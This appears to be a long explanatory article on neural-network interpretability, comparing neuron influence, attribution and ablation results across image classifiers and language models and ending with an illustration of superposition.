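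One class makes up a thousandth of those pictures, so most of a typical channel's effect must fall outside any single class. The total adds up the sizes of all the changes, including thousands of tiny ones, so the effect looks more spread out than it would if only large changes counted. Still, a channel can affect every goldfish picture without being specific to goldfish.

### Where the consistency comes from

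Pixels have a disadvantage in these comparisons because what a pixel shows changes whenever the object moves. In a table of loan applications, by contrast, the income column contains income for every applicant, so a class ranking of columns could be as consistent as a class ranking of neurons. It would therefore be wrong to extend the VGG16 experiment's contrast between neurons and pixels to input features in general.

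Even a single neuron in a convolutional layer is tied to one place in the image, much as a pixel is. A channel's score combines all the places, by summing or averaging over them. Some of the consistency that Selvaraju and colleagues found must come from this averaging. It would not be useful for pixels, because averaging the gradient over every pixel in a photograph would leave only one number per colour.

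The layers above the cut are another source of consistency. At the last hidden layer they make every instance's influence ranking for a logit the same, but attribution can still vary with the activations. The toy network with the score 2a₁ − a₂ gives an example at its second input, (1, 2):

| Input | Activations of a₁ and a₂ | Influences | Gradient times activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
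| (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 2 and −1 | 6 and −1 | 5 |
| (1, 2) | 3 and 0 | 2 and −1 | 6 and 0 | 6 |

The neuron a₂ is equally important for both inputs when measured by influence, but important only at (2, 1) when measured by attribution. Turning it off at (1, 2) does not change the network's output.

The cut in the VGG16 experiment was two layers earlier than the output, so the gradients there can vary, but only in a limited way. The gradient of the logit for class c with respect to neuron j is

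∂s_c/∂zⱼ = Σₖ w_ck × W_kj × (1 if neuron k is on, 0 if it is off)

Here k runs over the 4,096 neurons of the next layer, W_kj is the weight from neuron j to neuron k, and w_ck is the weight from neuron k to the logit. All the weights are fixed, so only the set of neurons that are on in that next layer can change from one picture to another.

Selvaraju and colleagues explain their result in the same way. A ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off, so two inputs with the same pattern of active neurons have identical gradients. They cite earlier work which found that this pattern varies much less within a class than between classes. Between the pixels and the logits, VGG16 has 15 layers of neurons that can switch, plus pooling steps that pass on only the largest value in each small area. Gradients should therefore agree less as the cut moves towards the pixels, even if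 the neurons represented nothing that people could recognise.

The sentiment classifier that Dhamdhere and colleagues studied also has few layers above its 256 convolutional channels, just a layer of ten neurons and the output. Across about 4,000 sentences, nearly every channel had conductance of only one sign, so it supported either positive or negative sentiment. A stable sign is unsurprising with so few layers above the channels. The size of a channel's contribution can still vary greatly from sentence to sentence, and is often zero.

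### Classes that contain several kinds of picture

Attributions, unlike influences, can reveal groups within a class. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) took three image classifiers, including VGG16, and computed the relevance of each channel for each training picture. They then looked for clusters among the pictures of a class. They measured relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the output back through the network one layer at a time.

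Separate clusters appeared for different types of hen, and for polar bears in different habitats. Some clusters exposed mistakes in ImageNet's labels. The "tiger cat" class has a cluster of real tigers, "passenger car" has one of buses, and "lacewing" has one of leopard lacewings, which are butterflies, a different kind of insect. An average over the tiger cat class mixes the channels that matter for striped pets with those that matter for tigers, so it may describe neither group well.

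Dreyer and colleagues choose the number of clusters in advance, and the procedure always returns that many, so finding several clusters isn't evidence in itself. The clusters also correspond to visible differences that weren't part of the procedure's input, which is better evidence. They don't report how often the top channel changes from one cluster to the next, which we would need to know to judge whether the same channel is the most important throughout a class.

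Attributions can also be similar for different classes. The typical relevance scores for bramblings and robins, two small birds with orange-brown colouring, had a similarity of 80 per cent, far above the correlation of 0.076 that Selvaraju and colleagues found between classes. The two figures use different measures, and the birds are a hand-picked pair, but we would expect some difference. Similar pictures activate the same channels, which makes their attributions more similar, whereas gradients depend mainly on which class score is being explained.

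The most direct approach is to count how often each neuron recurs. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) does this for chains of influential neurons, one per picture. It reports clustering within classes and similar neurons across classes with related meanings, which fits the similar-order claim. However, a neuron can recur often in a class without being the most important in any of its pictures.

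### Five language models and six tasks

The strongest evidence against consistency comes from language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* studies five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, choosing which of two names completes a sentence, and answering three sets of multiple-choice questions, on the colours of objects, easy school science and hard school science.

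For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers scored every MLP neuron and kept the top 10 per cent as that example's circuit. They defined the task circuit as the neurons that appear in at least half of these circuits, then calculated what share of each example's circuit belongs to it. A high share means the network uses mostly the same neurons across examples.

They repeated this with larger units (attention heads and whole MLP blocks), using two attribution methods. One is a version of integrated gradients that varies the model's input. The other, RelP, needs only one backward pass, through a copy of the network with simplified nonlinear steps.

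| | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, RelP | Heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that is in the task circuit | 3.9% | 4.5% | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Average extra loss of accuracy from ablating the task circuit instead of random units | 49% | 50% | 56% | 11% |
| Average specificity gap, in percentage points | 29.4 | 26.8 | 0.7 | 5.4 |

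So more than 95 per cent of a typical example's important neurons are important for fewer than half of the other examples. If the task circuit includes only neurons important for at least three quarters of the examples, it contains less than 2 per cent of a typical example's important neurons, and at 85 per cent of the examples it contains practically none. Hardly any neuron is in the top tenth for every example, so a neuron that comes first every time must be very rare in these tasks. But on Yavuz's ten questions about capital cities, one neuron had the largest effect every time, although its activation hardly varied.

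The 10 per cent cut-off somewhat exaggerates the inconsistency. In Gemma 2 2B, it selects about 24,000 neurons per example, and many of them must have effects so small that their order is mostly noise. With a 1 per cent cut-off, an addition circuit in that model has about 2,400 neurons, and about 350 neurons recur in at least half of the examples, compared with about 850 at 10 per cent. The recurring neurons can therefore make up as much as 15 per cent of the smaller circuit but only 4 per cent of the larger one. Consistency is higher near the top of the ranking, but it is still low.

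The high figures for heads and MLP blocks are partly due to the small number of MLP blocks available. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks in total, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and a circuit contains 24 components. On the addition task, almost all of those 24 are MLP blocks. Any two selections of 24 blocks from 26 share at least 22, so the circuits for different examples would overlap heavily whichever blocks were selected. The Llama and Qwen circuits include many more attention heads, so their overlap is better evidence that the same components matter across examples.

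### What happens when the recurring neurons go off

The few neurons that do recur matter a great deal, even though they are a small part of each example's circuit. The researchers set the task circuit to zero, measured accuracy on 200 new examples, and compared the result with ablating an equally large random set of neurons from outside the circuit. Ablating the task circuit lowered accuracy by more, and the difference averaged about half of the model's original accuracy.

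Two tasks were exceptions. On the logic task the extra loss was small, but some models were barely better than guessing to begin with. On the task with two names, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, although the models had started at 100 per cent.

The specificity gap is the damage from turning off a task's own circuit minus the average damage from turning off the circuits of the other five tasks. The gap was nearly 30 percentage points for neurons. With integrated gradients, it was close to zero for heads and MLP blocks, because the circuits of different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Setting activations to their averages instead of zero gave similar results, with slightly larger gaps for neurons (36.1 and 30.7 points).

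The important heads and MLP blocks are thus consistent across the examples of a task, but they don't distinguish it from other tasks. The important neurons do, though they vary between examples. High agreement between instances is only informative about a class or task if other classes or tasks don't produce the same list of important components.

Testing whether the damage is equal also requires ablating each example's own top units, which these ablations don't do. The study makes this comparison once, on the task with two names in Gemma 2 2B, but it ablates features learned by a separate network instead of neurons. Ablating the 256 features that recur in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100 per cent. Ablating each example's own top 10 per cent of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000.

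The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name change from example to example. The two sets differed in size, with an example's own set containing about 1,100 to 3,100 features. Size might explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

### Arithmetic neurons that respond to particular numbers

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) explain in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* why the important neurons change from one arithmetic problem to the next. They studied four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They ranked the MLP neurons in the middle and later layers by the average effect of replacing each neuron's activation with its activation on another prompt, and examined the top 200 in each of these layers.

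Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of these neurons to simple numerical patterns. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls in a certain range. Each neuron raises the right answer's logit only a little, and the model gets the answer right because many of these small increases add up.

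They then turned off neurons whose patterns matched a given prompt. This lowered accuracy far more than turning off the same number of neurons whose patterns didn't match. A neuron that helps with arithmetic on average can therefore be useless for a particular sum, as neuron A was for half of its class.

A long enough list of a class's top neurons can still cover every instance. When Nikankin and colleagues kept the top 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5 per cent of the total, and set the rest in those layers to their averages, the model still answered correctly. The 200 were the best on average over many prompts, but the model used only some of them on any one prompt. A class ranking can therefore identify a useful pool of neurons even when its order is wrong for most instances, and the order matters less as the list gets longer.

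### How far a task resembles a class

In an image class, the output being explained is the same for every instance, such as the goldfish score for every goldfish picture. On the addition task, the output changes with each example, because the neurons' scores measure how they affect the probability of the correct answer. The correct answer is 110 for 47 + 63 and 51 for 20 + 31.

Comparing two sums is therefore more like comparing pictures of different classes, such as a goldfish and a bee, than comparing two pictures of goldfish. On VGG16, the correlation between pictures of different classes was 0.076, so low agreement between sums is consistent with high agreement within a class.

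The number of possible answers can't be the whole explanation, though. The colour and science questions both have lettered options as answers, yet in Gemma 2 2B, about 6,900 neurons recur in at least half of the colour questions and only about 170 in at least half of the hard science questions. The colour questions all follow one template, while the science questions cover many subjects. Varied inputs reduce agreement even when the answers come from the same short list, and the same may be true of a varied image class.

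The image experiments also used a different measure, influence. The language-model scores multiply a slope by the difference between the neuron's activations on two prompts, and the second prompt also changes from example to example. These scores cover neurons in every layer, whereas each image experiment used one late layer, where gradients can vary less.

Subject-verb agreement is closer to an image class, because every example involves the same choice between a singular and a plural verb. Arora and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their average attribution over 300 training pairs of sentences and tested the ranking on 40 new pairs. Setting all but the top 200 or so neurons to their average values left the model's preference for the right verb almost intact, while setting those 200 to their averages almost eliminated it.

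Here a ranking averaged over many instances clearly works on new ones. The fixed sentence templates help, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each word position. They didn't compare the average ranking with rankings made for each sentence, which might have needed fewer neurons.

The same neuron can matter across a task's examples, even when their answers differ, if it handles a step that all the examples share. Arora and colleagues asked a related model 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. One late neuron is active when the model is about to name a state capital. Changing only that neuron's strength switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions.

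A fairer comparison with image classes would use many sums with the same answer, such as 47 + 63 and 20 + 90, and rank the neurons for each sum by their effect on the logit of 110. If Nikankin and colleagues are right about what the neurons do, those that respond to a range of results should rank high in nearly every sum, while those that respond to the numbers being added should still rank high in only some.

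## How far class scores fall when top neurons are turned off

Turning off a network's top neurons can lower a class's score a lot without changing the network's answer. Suppose the logits are 12 for "sports car" and 8 for "convertible", and no other class comes close. If an ablation lowers the "sports car" logit by a quarter, to 9, the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.73, but the answer is still "sports car". Few experiments on classifiers report the score itself. Most report how often the label changes or how much accuracy falls, and neither measures how far the scores fell.

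### Four channels per photograph

In the 2018 preprint that introduced conductance, Dhamdhere and colleagues tested it on 100 ImageNet photographs. They ranked the 5,484 channels in nine layers of Inception V1 separately for each photograph, and turned a channel off by setting its output to zero.

In the first test they turned off the top ten channels one at a time and recorded how far the logit of the predicted class fell. They did the same for three rival scores, and ran a similar test on their sentiment classifier with 100 sentences. These are the correlations between each score and the fall:

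| Score | Inception V1 | Sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Gradient times activation comes first partly because of how the test works, as Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge. It estimates the effect of ablating a single neuron, and the 0.92 shows that the estimate is accurate for single channels. That doesn't make it a better measure of a channel's share of the score.

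In the second test they turned channels off together, in order of conductance, until the label changed. This took 3.7 channels on average. Only three photographs needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. When they turned off the top ten channels by influence instead, the label changed on only five of the 100 photographs. They didn't try random channels, but the influence result partly makes up for this, because it shows that turning off ten channels doesn't usually change the label.

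Some channels raise the winning score and others lower it, and in the sentiment classifier the two largely cancelled out on most sentences. If the supporting channels add 20 to a logit and the opposing ones subtract 15, the logit is 5, and turning off a quarter of the support brings it to zero. In a network like this, turning off the strongest supporting channels first will always make the score fall steeply, because the opposing channels stay on. A steep fall after turning off four channels therefore doesn't show that those four supply most of the evidence for a label.

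### Why influence did better in VGG16

Influence looks almost useless in that second test, yet the class output fell steeply when Leino and colleagues turned off VGG16's neurons in order of influence. The two experiments have little in common:

| | Inception V1 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked | 5,484 channels | 4,096 single neurons |
| Layers | Nine, in one ranking | The first fully connected layer |
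| Slopes averaged over | A line from a black image to the photograph | The photograph itself, or its class |
| Number turned off | 10, or 0.2 per cent | A growing percentage of the layer, where 1 per cent is 41 neurons |
| What was measured | Whether the label changed | The output for the predicted class |

The number of neurons turned off probably matters most, because some high-influence neurons are already at zero on any given photograph, and turning those off has no effect. If nine in ten were at zero, turning off the top ten would change only one neuron, while turning off the top 400 would change 40.

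Ranking nine layers together also puts influence at a disadvantage. Conductances can be compared between layers because they add up to the same total in each one. Influences have no common total, and a channel's influence is summed over all its positions. A channel has 784 positions in the first of the nine layers and 49 in the last, so an early channel can reach a high total just because it has more terms. Finally, the measure used for VGG16 counts any fall in the output, including falls too small to change a label. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

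The negative correlation in the sentiment classifier is harder to explain. Dhamdhere and colleagues note that influence leaves out two factors that conductance includes: the input's distance from the baseline and the neuron's slope with respect to the input. They attribute the correlation to the distance, because the numbers that represent the words are mostly negative. But the two factors are always multiplied together, so negative inputs can still raise a neuron's activation. Summed over the inputs, their product is the neuron's change from its baseline activation.

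A correlation can also be negative even when every influence has the right sign. For example, suppose two neurons feed straight into the output, with influences of 1 and 2 and activations of 2 and 0.5. Turning off the first lowers the score by 2, and turning off the second lowers it by 1. Both influences are correctly positive, but the neuron with the larger influence causes the smaller drop.

### Single channels in scene classifiers

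The conductance test ranked channels for one photograph at a time, whereas Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) studied whole classes in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They turned off one channel at a time and measured accuracy on each class, using 200 validation photographs per class.

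One channel in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Turning it off lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Turning off a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. When channels in this layer were turned off one at a time, more than half lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points, but none changed overall accuracy by as much as one point.

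The largest drop among 365 classes will look impressive partly by chance. As the study's best check against this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, so that each new coordinate mixed many channels, and turned off one coordinate at a time. The largest drop was smaller than with real channels. This result also supports treating individual channels as the units of explanation, since turning off an arbitrary mixture of them does less class-specific damage.

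Zhou and colleagues then removed several channels per class, choosing at each step the one whose removal lowered the class's accuracy most. Averaged over all classes, removing five channels lowered accuracy by about 28 percentage points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing random sets of channels made almost no difference. Accuracy started at only about 50 per cent, so removing ten of the 256 channels eliminated most of it. The measured drops are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers seem to have used the same photographs to choose the channels and to measure the effect of removing them.

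### Twenty channels per class

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) avoided that problem in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They trained VGG16 on the same 365 scenes and studied the 512 channels of its last convolutional layer. For each class, they turned off each channel separately and ranked the channels by how much the class's accuracy fell on training photographs. They then turned off groups of channels and measured accuracy on new photographs.

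Their class accuracy comes from a two-way test, in which the network has to tell one class from a mixture of all the others and guessing gives 50 per cent. These are the results for ski resorts:

| Channels turned off | Two-way accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
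| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The top four channels respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Results for other classes were similar. Turning off each class's top 20 channels reduced two-way accuracy to an average of 53.0 per cent, close to guessing, while turning off the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. Turning off the 492 is a more demanding control than turning off 20 random channels, because it involves almost 25 times as many.

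Bau and colleagues conclude that removing the ski resort channels hardly affected accuracy over all classes, which fell by 0.7 points. But an average over 365 classes doesn't show how the losses were spread. A fall of 0.7 points means the classes lost about 255 points in total. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of those, so the other classes lost at least 155. That could be about half a point each, or about 30 points each for five snowy or mountainous scenes. The second possibility is quite plausible, because channels for snow and mountains are surely useful for other scenes too.

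*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise reports that some units matter for most classes, some for only a few, and some for none.

### Shapley values for neurons

Both scene studies worked within one layer at a time. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) object to treating the neurons of one layer as input features, because the scores then ignore interactions with neurons in other layers. They instead rank all 17,216 channels of Inception-v3, a later version of Google's classifier, in a single calculation.

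Their method comes from cooperative game theory. Start with every channel off, turn the channels on one by one in a random order, and record how much the network's performance rises at each step. A channel's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. In symbols,

φᵢ = average over orders of [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

where S is the set of channels that come before channel i, and V is the performance of the network when only the channels in brackets are on. "Off" here means fixed at the channel's average output.

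In the redundant pair from earlier, whichever neuron is added first raises the output by 1, and the other adds nothing. Each therefore has a Shapley value of one half, whereas ablating it alone would give zero.

Ghorbani and Zou's method also divides credit between layers. If a neuron passes its signal to a single neuron in the next layer, which passes it to the output, their method gives each neuron half the credit, because the output needs both. An attribution computed at either layer alone credits that layer's neuron with the whole output. The two answers are compatible because each single-layer attribution explains the whole output at its own layer. For the same reason, scores from several single-layer attributions can't be added up as shares of one total.

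Calculating the exact values would take an impossible number of network runs, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders of the channels and stop testing a channel once it is clear whether it belongs in the top 100. They tested the ranking on 25,000 ImageNet photographs that they hadn't used to calculate it. Turning off the top 10 channels lowered overall accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, turning off the top 20 lowered it to 8 per cent, and turning off the top 30 lowered it to chance. Turning off 20 random channels had no effect. When channels were ranked by conductance, about twice as many had to be turned off for a similar drop in accuracy.

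To rank channels for a class, they defined V as the share of that class's photographs that the network recognised. The paper shows results for four classes: carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells. For carousels, accuracy fell to 20 per cent without the top 10 channels and to 8 per cent without the top 20. When the channels were ranked by conductance instead, accuracy fell to 64 and 40 per cent.

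Removing 40 channels sharply reduced recognition of all four classes but left overall accuracy about the same. Overall accuracy held steady partly because Ghorbani and Zou excluded the 20 per cent of channels that contribute most to it before they made the class rankings. The remaining channels are specific to the class, but the most important channels for recognising a zebra may be among those they excluded.

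Shapley values also have a built-in advantage over conductance in this test because they measure the average effect on accuracy of switching channels on and off, which is very close to what the test measures. Conductance instead divides up a score relative to a black image.

### Effects of training on the fall

The damage depends on the network's training as well as on the ranking. When Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet with a random half of the last convolutional layer's channels off at each step, turning off a single channel in that layer did much less damage to the worst-hit class. Information about each class had spread over more channels, and channels in the layer below had become more important to individual classes.

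Ghorbani and Zou ran a similar test on SqueezeNet, a small network that they trained to predict gender from photographs of faces. Training with channels randomly turned off made the network more robust, but removing its top 30 channels still destroyed its performance.

Turning off randomly chosen neurons can lower accuracy more in one network than in another. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained some networks on correctly labelled pictures and others on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. As they turned off more randomly chosen units, the memorising networks lost accuracy sooner. They also trained 200 networks of identical design on correctly labelled pictures. The five that did best on new pictures were more robust to random removal than the five that did worst. A steep fall in a class's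 score when its top neurons are turned off should therefore be compared with the fall when random neurons are turned off in the same network.

### Groups of channels across 1,000 classes

Melander and colleagues ran the most extensive recent test, applying a method called CODEC to ResNet-50. They used integrated gradients to calculate the channel scores described earlier, then trained a sparse autoencoder on those scores. This small network rebuilds each photograph's list of scores from a few recurring patterns, or "modes". Each mode is a group of channels that tend to contribute together. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they found the mode whose strength best tracked the class and turned off the channels with the largest weights in it.

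Turning off 2 per cent of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched black widow spiders, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across all classes, eliminating a class took fewer channels with these modes than with modes built from activations. The damage became much more specific to the target class from about the seventh of the network's 16 blocks. The approach also worked on a group of classes. Removing the channels of the "dog" modes from late blocks left the network unable to classify dogs, with little damage to other classes.

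As a control, Melander and colleagues measured the accuracy of another, randomly chosen class with the same channels turned off. This tests how specific the damage is, but it doesn't show how turning off an equal number of random channels would affect the target class. They also found the modes and tested them on photographs from the same collection. That may matter little with 50,000 photographs, but new photographs would have been a stricter test.

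The effects were weaker on ViT-B, a vision transformer. Turning off an entire MLP in one of its blocks lowered accuracy by only about 10 per cent, because the residual stream bypasses it, so turning off the top neurons in a single MLP could not do much damage, however they were ranked. In the residual stream, modes were built from activations. Surprisingly, turning off their channels in the deeper half of the network hurt other classes more than the target. Channels that were highly active for a class apparently made the network less likely to predict it.

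### Neurons that respond to angry and happy voices

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) tests an audio model that learned without labels, by filling in missing parts of recordings. The model has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. A linear classifier, trained on the model's output, assigns each recording to a class.

One study looked for neurons that are active on recordings of a few classes and rarely on the rest, rather than ranking neurons by their effect on the output. In a collection of actors' voices, 22 such neurons were associated with both anger and happiness. Setting those 22 to zero lowered accuracy for both emotions and changed accuracy for the others only slightly. Turning off 22 random neurons had smaller effects, spread across all the emotions.

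The results for music are less clear. Kawamura and colleagues turned off 26 neurons associated with both classical music and jazz, two genres the classifier had been recognising perfectly. They report that accuracy improved for country and pop, and that turning off 26 random neurons changed nothing. They suggest that the model had mislabelled some recordings because it relied too heavily on the 26 neurons. The improvement shows that these neurons affect classification, but it isn't evidence that the classifier needs them to recognise classical music and jazz.

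### Keeping only the top neurons

Researchers can also turn off everything except the top neurons and check whether the network still recognises the class. Leino and colleagues did this in VGG16's first fully connected layer. For each class, they kept some of the neurons with the largest positive influence and some with the most negative influence, and set the rest of the 4,096 to zero. They used the resulting network, which they call an expert, as a yes-or-no detector for the class, with yes meaning that the class still had the highest score.

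Recall is the share of the class's pictures that a detector recognises. Leino and colleagues measured it for five random classes, and made a second set of experts from the most active neurons for comparison:

| Class | Whole network | Experts by influence | Experts by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
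| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

None of the detectors produced a false positive. The best influence-based experts kept less than a quarter of the layer, and as little as 1 per cent was enough to match the whole network. Activation-based experts needed at least half of the layer to match it, and recognised nothing when they kept close to 1 per cent. Leino and colleagues tried many sizes and picked the ones with the best recall, which inflates the results for both kinds of expert but shouldn't favour either.

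A network can get better at recognising chainsaws when it loses most of a layer, because the lost neurons also supported other classes. For example, a picture of a chainsaw might have logits of 5 for "chainsaw" and 6 for "power drill". If the discarded neurons supplied 1 of the first and 4 of the second, removing them leaves logits of 4 and 2, and the network now classifies the picture correctly even though the chainsaw score has fallen. Recall therefore shows whether the kept neurons favour the class over its rivals, but not how much of the class's own score they supply.

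With only the top 20 channels on, the scene classifier of Bau and colleagues also kept most of its two-way accuracy for ski resorts, scoring 77.7 per cent. But this measure gives equal weight to recognising ski resorts and rejecting other scenes, so the score can be fairly high despite many false alarms. A network that recognised 90 per cent of ski resorts but called 35 per cent of other scenes ski resorts would score about the same. Since overall accuracy had dropped to 2.1 per cent, the network must have misclassified nearly all other scenes, and some of its wrong answers may well have been "ski resort".

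### Whether the network used the neurons that are enough

A small set of neurons may be enough to reproduce a network's answer without being what the network used to reach it. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) shows how serious this problem can be for methods that explain a prediction by searching the whole network for the smallest set of neurons that leaves the output unchanged. As the search removes neurons, the layers above receive different inputs, and neurons that were at zero on the original picture can switch on. The search may then keep these neurons.

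To show this, they wrote a search that never removes a neuron while its activation is zero. They ran it on VGG16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs until 10 per cent of the neurons were left. About 69 per cent of the remaining neurons had been inactive on the original photograph, so they can't have contributed to the original output.

Khakzar and colleagues designed this search to fail, so the 69 per cent isn't typical. With a published method that wasn't designed to fail, about 8 per cent of the kept neurons had been inactive, and the share was higher when the search started from random settings. Khakzar and colleagues recommend choosing neurons by gradient times activation or a version of integrated gradients. Both give zero to any inactive neuron, so neither can pick one out as important.

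This failure can't affect the experts or the ski resort test, because each removes neurons from only one layer. Neurons in the same layer of these networks don't feed into one another, so the ones that stay on keep their original activations. But inactive neurons in later layers can still switch on and produce the right answer in a new way.

The more general objection does apply. In the redundant pair, both neurons were active, but either alone is enough to produce the output. The evidence for the ski resort channels is stronger, because the network could still recognise the class with only those 20 channels and could barely recognise it without them. If the other 492 channels could fully replace the 20, removing them wouldn't have reduced recognition so much.

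### Selective neurons that do little damage

Many researchers look for important neurons by finding the ones that respond mainly to a single class. Morcos and colleagues tested whether such neurons matter more when they go off. They measured selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on goldfish and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The measure is 1 for a neuron that responds to only one class, and 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all of them.

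Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero in three kinds of network and measured how much performance fell across all classes. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from turning it off was 0.095. In a convolutional network for small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so turning off more selective channels tended to do less damage. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, turning off selective channels did no more damage than turning off others. The researchers warn that studying highly selective neurons may give a misleading picture of how a network works.

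One reply is that selectivity doesn't measure influence, because it depends only on which pictures activate a neuron, not on what the later layers do with that activation. A neuron that responds only to goldfish has a selectivity of 1 even if all its outgoing weights are zero. A neuron can also add 3 to the goldfish logit every time and still have a selectivity of 0, if it responds equally to every class. The poor results for activation in the conductance test and in the experts fit this, since activation also leaves out the later layers.

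Zhou and colleagues reply instead that Morcos and colleagues measured damage over all classes together. On AlexNet, they too found that removing selective channels did less damage overall. But the more selective a channel was, the more its removal damaged the worst-hit class. They also trained a simple model to predict which of the 365 classes would suffer most from removing a channel, based on the channel's selectivity for each class. It was right for 38 per cent of the channels in two networks it hadn't been trained on. Guessing at random would be right less than 1 per cent of the time.

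Comparing neurons from different layers also obscures the link between selectivity and damage. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, removed increasing numbers of neurons from small fully connected networks, in order of a similar measure of selectivity. Selectivity was a poor guide to damage across a whole network, but within a single layer of ReLU neurons, removing selective neurons did more damage.

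This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. For example, suppose two early neurons have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and turning them off lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points, respectively. Two late neurons have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and turning them off lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. The more selective neuron matters more in both layers, but across all four neurons, the more selective ones seem to matter less. Morcos and colleagues looked at layers separately, and most of their negative correlation came from the early ones. They found no relationship in later layers, so the paradox explains only part of the disagreement. They removed single units, whereas Amjad and colleagues removed many together, which may account for some of the rest.

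Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, suggest that selectivity matters only in neurons that are also highly active. They studied AlexNet, VGG16 and two newer image classifiers, all trained on ImageNet. For each class, they sorted a layer's neurons into 16 equal groups by selectivity (how much more active a neuron was on that class than on others) and overall activity. They turned off one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of its 1,000 possible answers.

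Turning off the most selective and most active group of neurons did the most damage in all four networks. In AlexNet and VGG16, most other groups had little effect, including groups that were just as selective but less active. This makes sense because setting a neuron to zero changes little if it was already close to zero. The most damaging group's effect varied greatly between classes. In AlexNet, turning off one such group lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on average, while no group lowered "junco", a small bird, by more than 60.

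## Neurons compared with learned features in language models

A score for a single neuron is easiest to use if the neuron stands for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a left-facing curve. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it instead responds to several unrelated things. Most neurons in language models don't resemble those in the ideal classifier. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation for only 5,203 neurons, fewer than 2 per cent.

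### Three colours in two neurons

One explanation is superposition: a network represents more concepts than a layer has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across several of them. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with three colours and two neurons:

red = (1, 0)

green = (−1/2, √3/2)

blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

To read a colour back, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that colour's pattern, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero. Pure green gives 1/4 + 3/4 = 1 for green. For blue it gives 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2, which becomes 0, and so does the reading for red. Here are the readings for each pure colour, in the order red, green, blue:

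| Colour present | Both neurons on | Neuron 1 off | Neuron 2 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Green | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Blue | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

Turning off neuron 1 deletes red and weakens green and blue. Turning off neuron 2 leaves red unchanged but makes green and blue identical. Neither ablation removes only green, but subtracting green's whole activation pattern does. For example, a mixture of red and green has activations (1/2, √3/2), and subtracting green's pattern, (−1/2, √3/2), leaves (1, 0), which is pure red.

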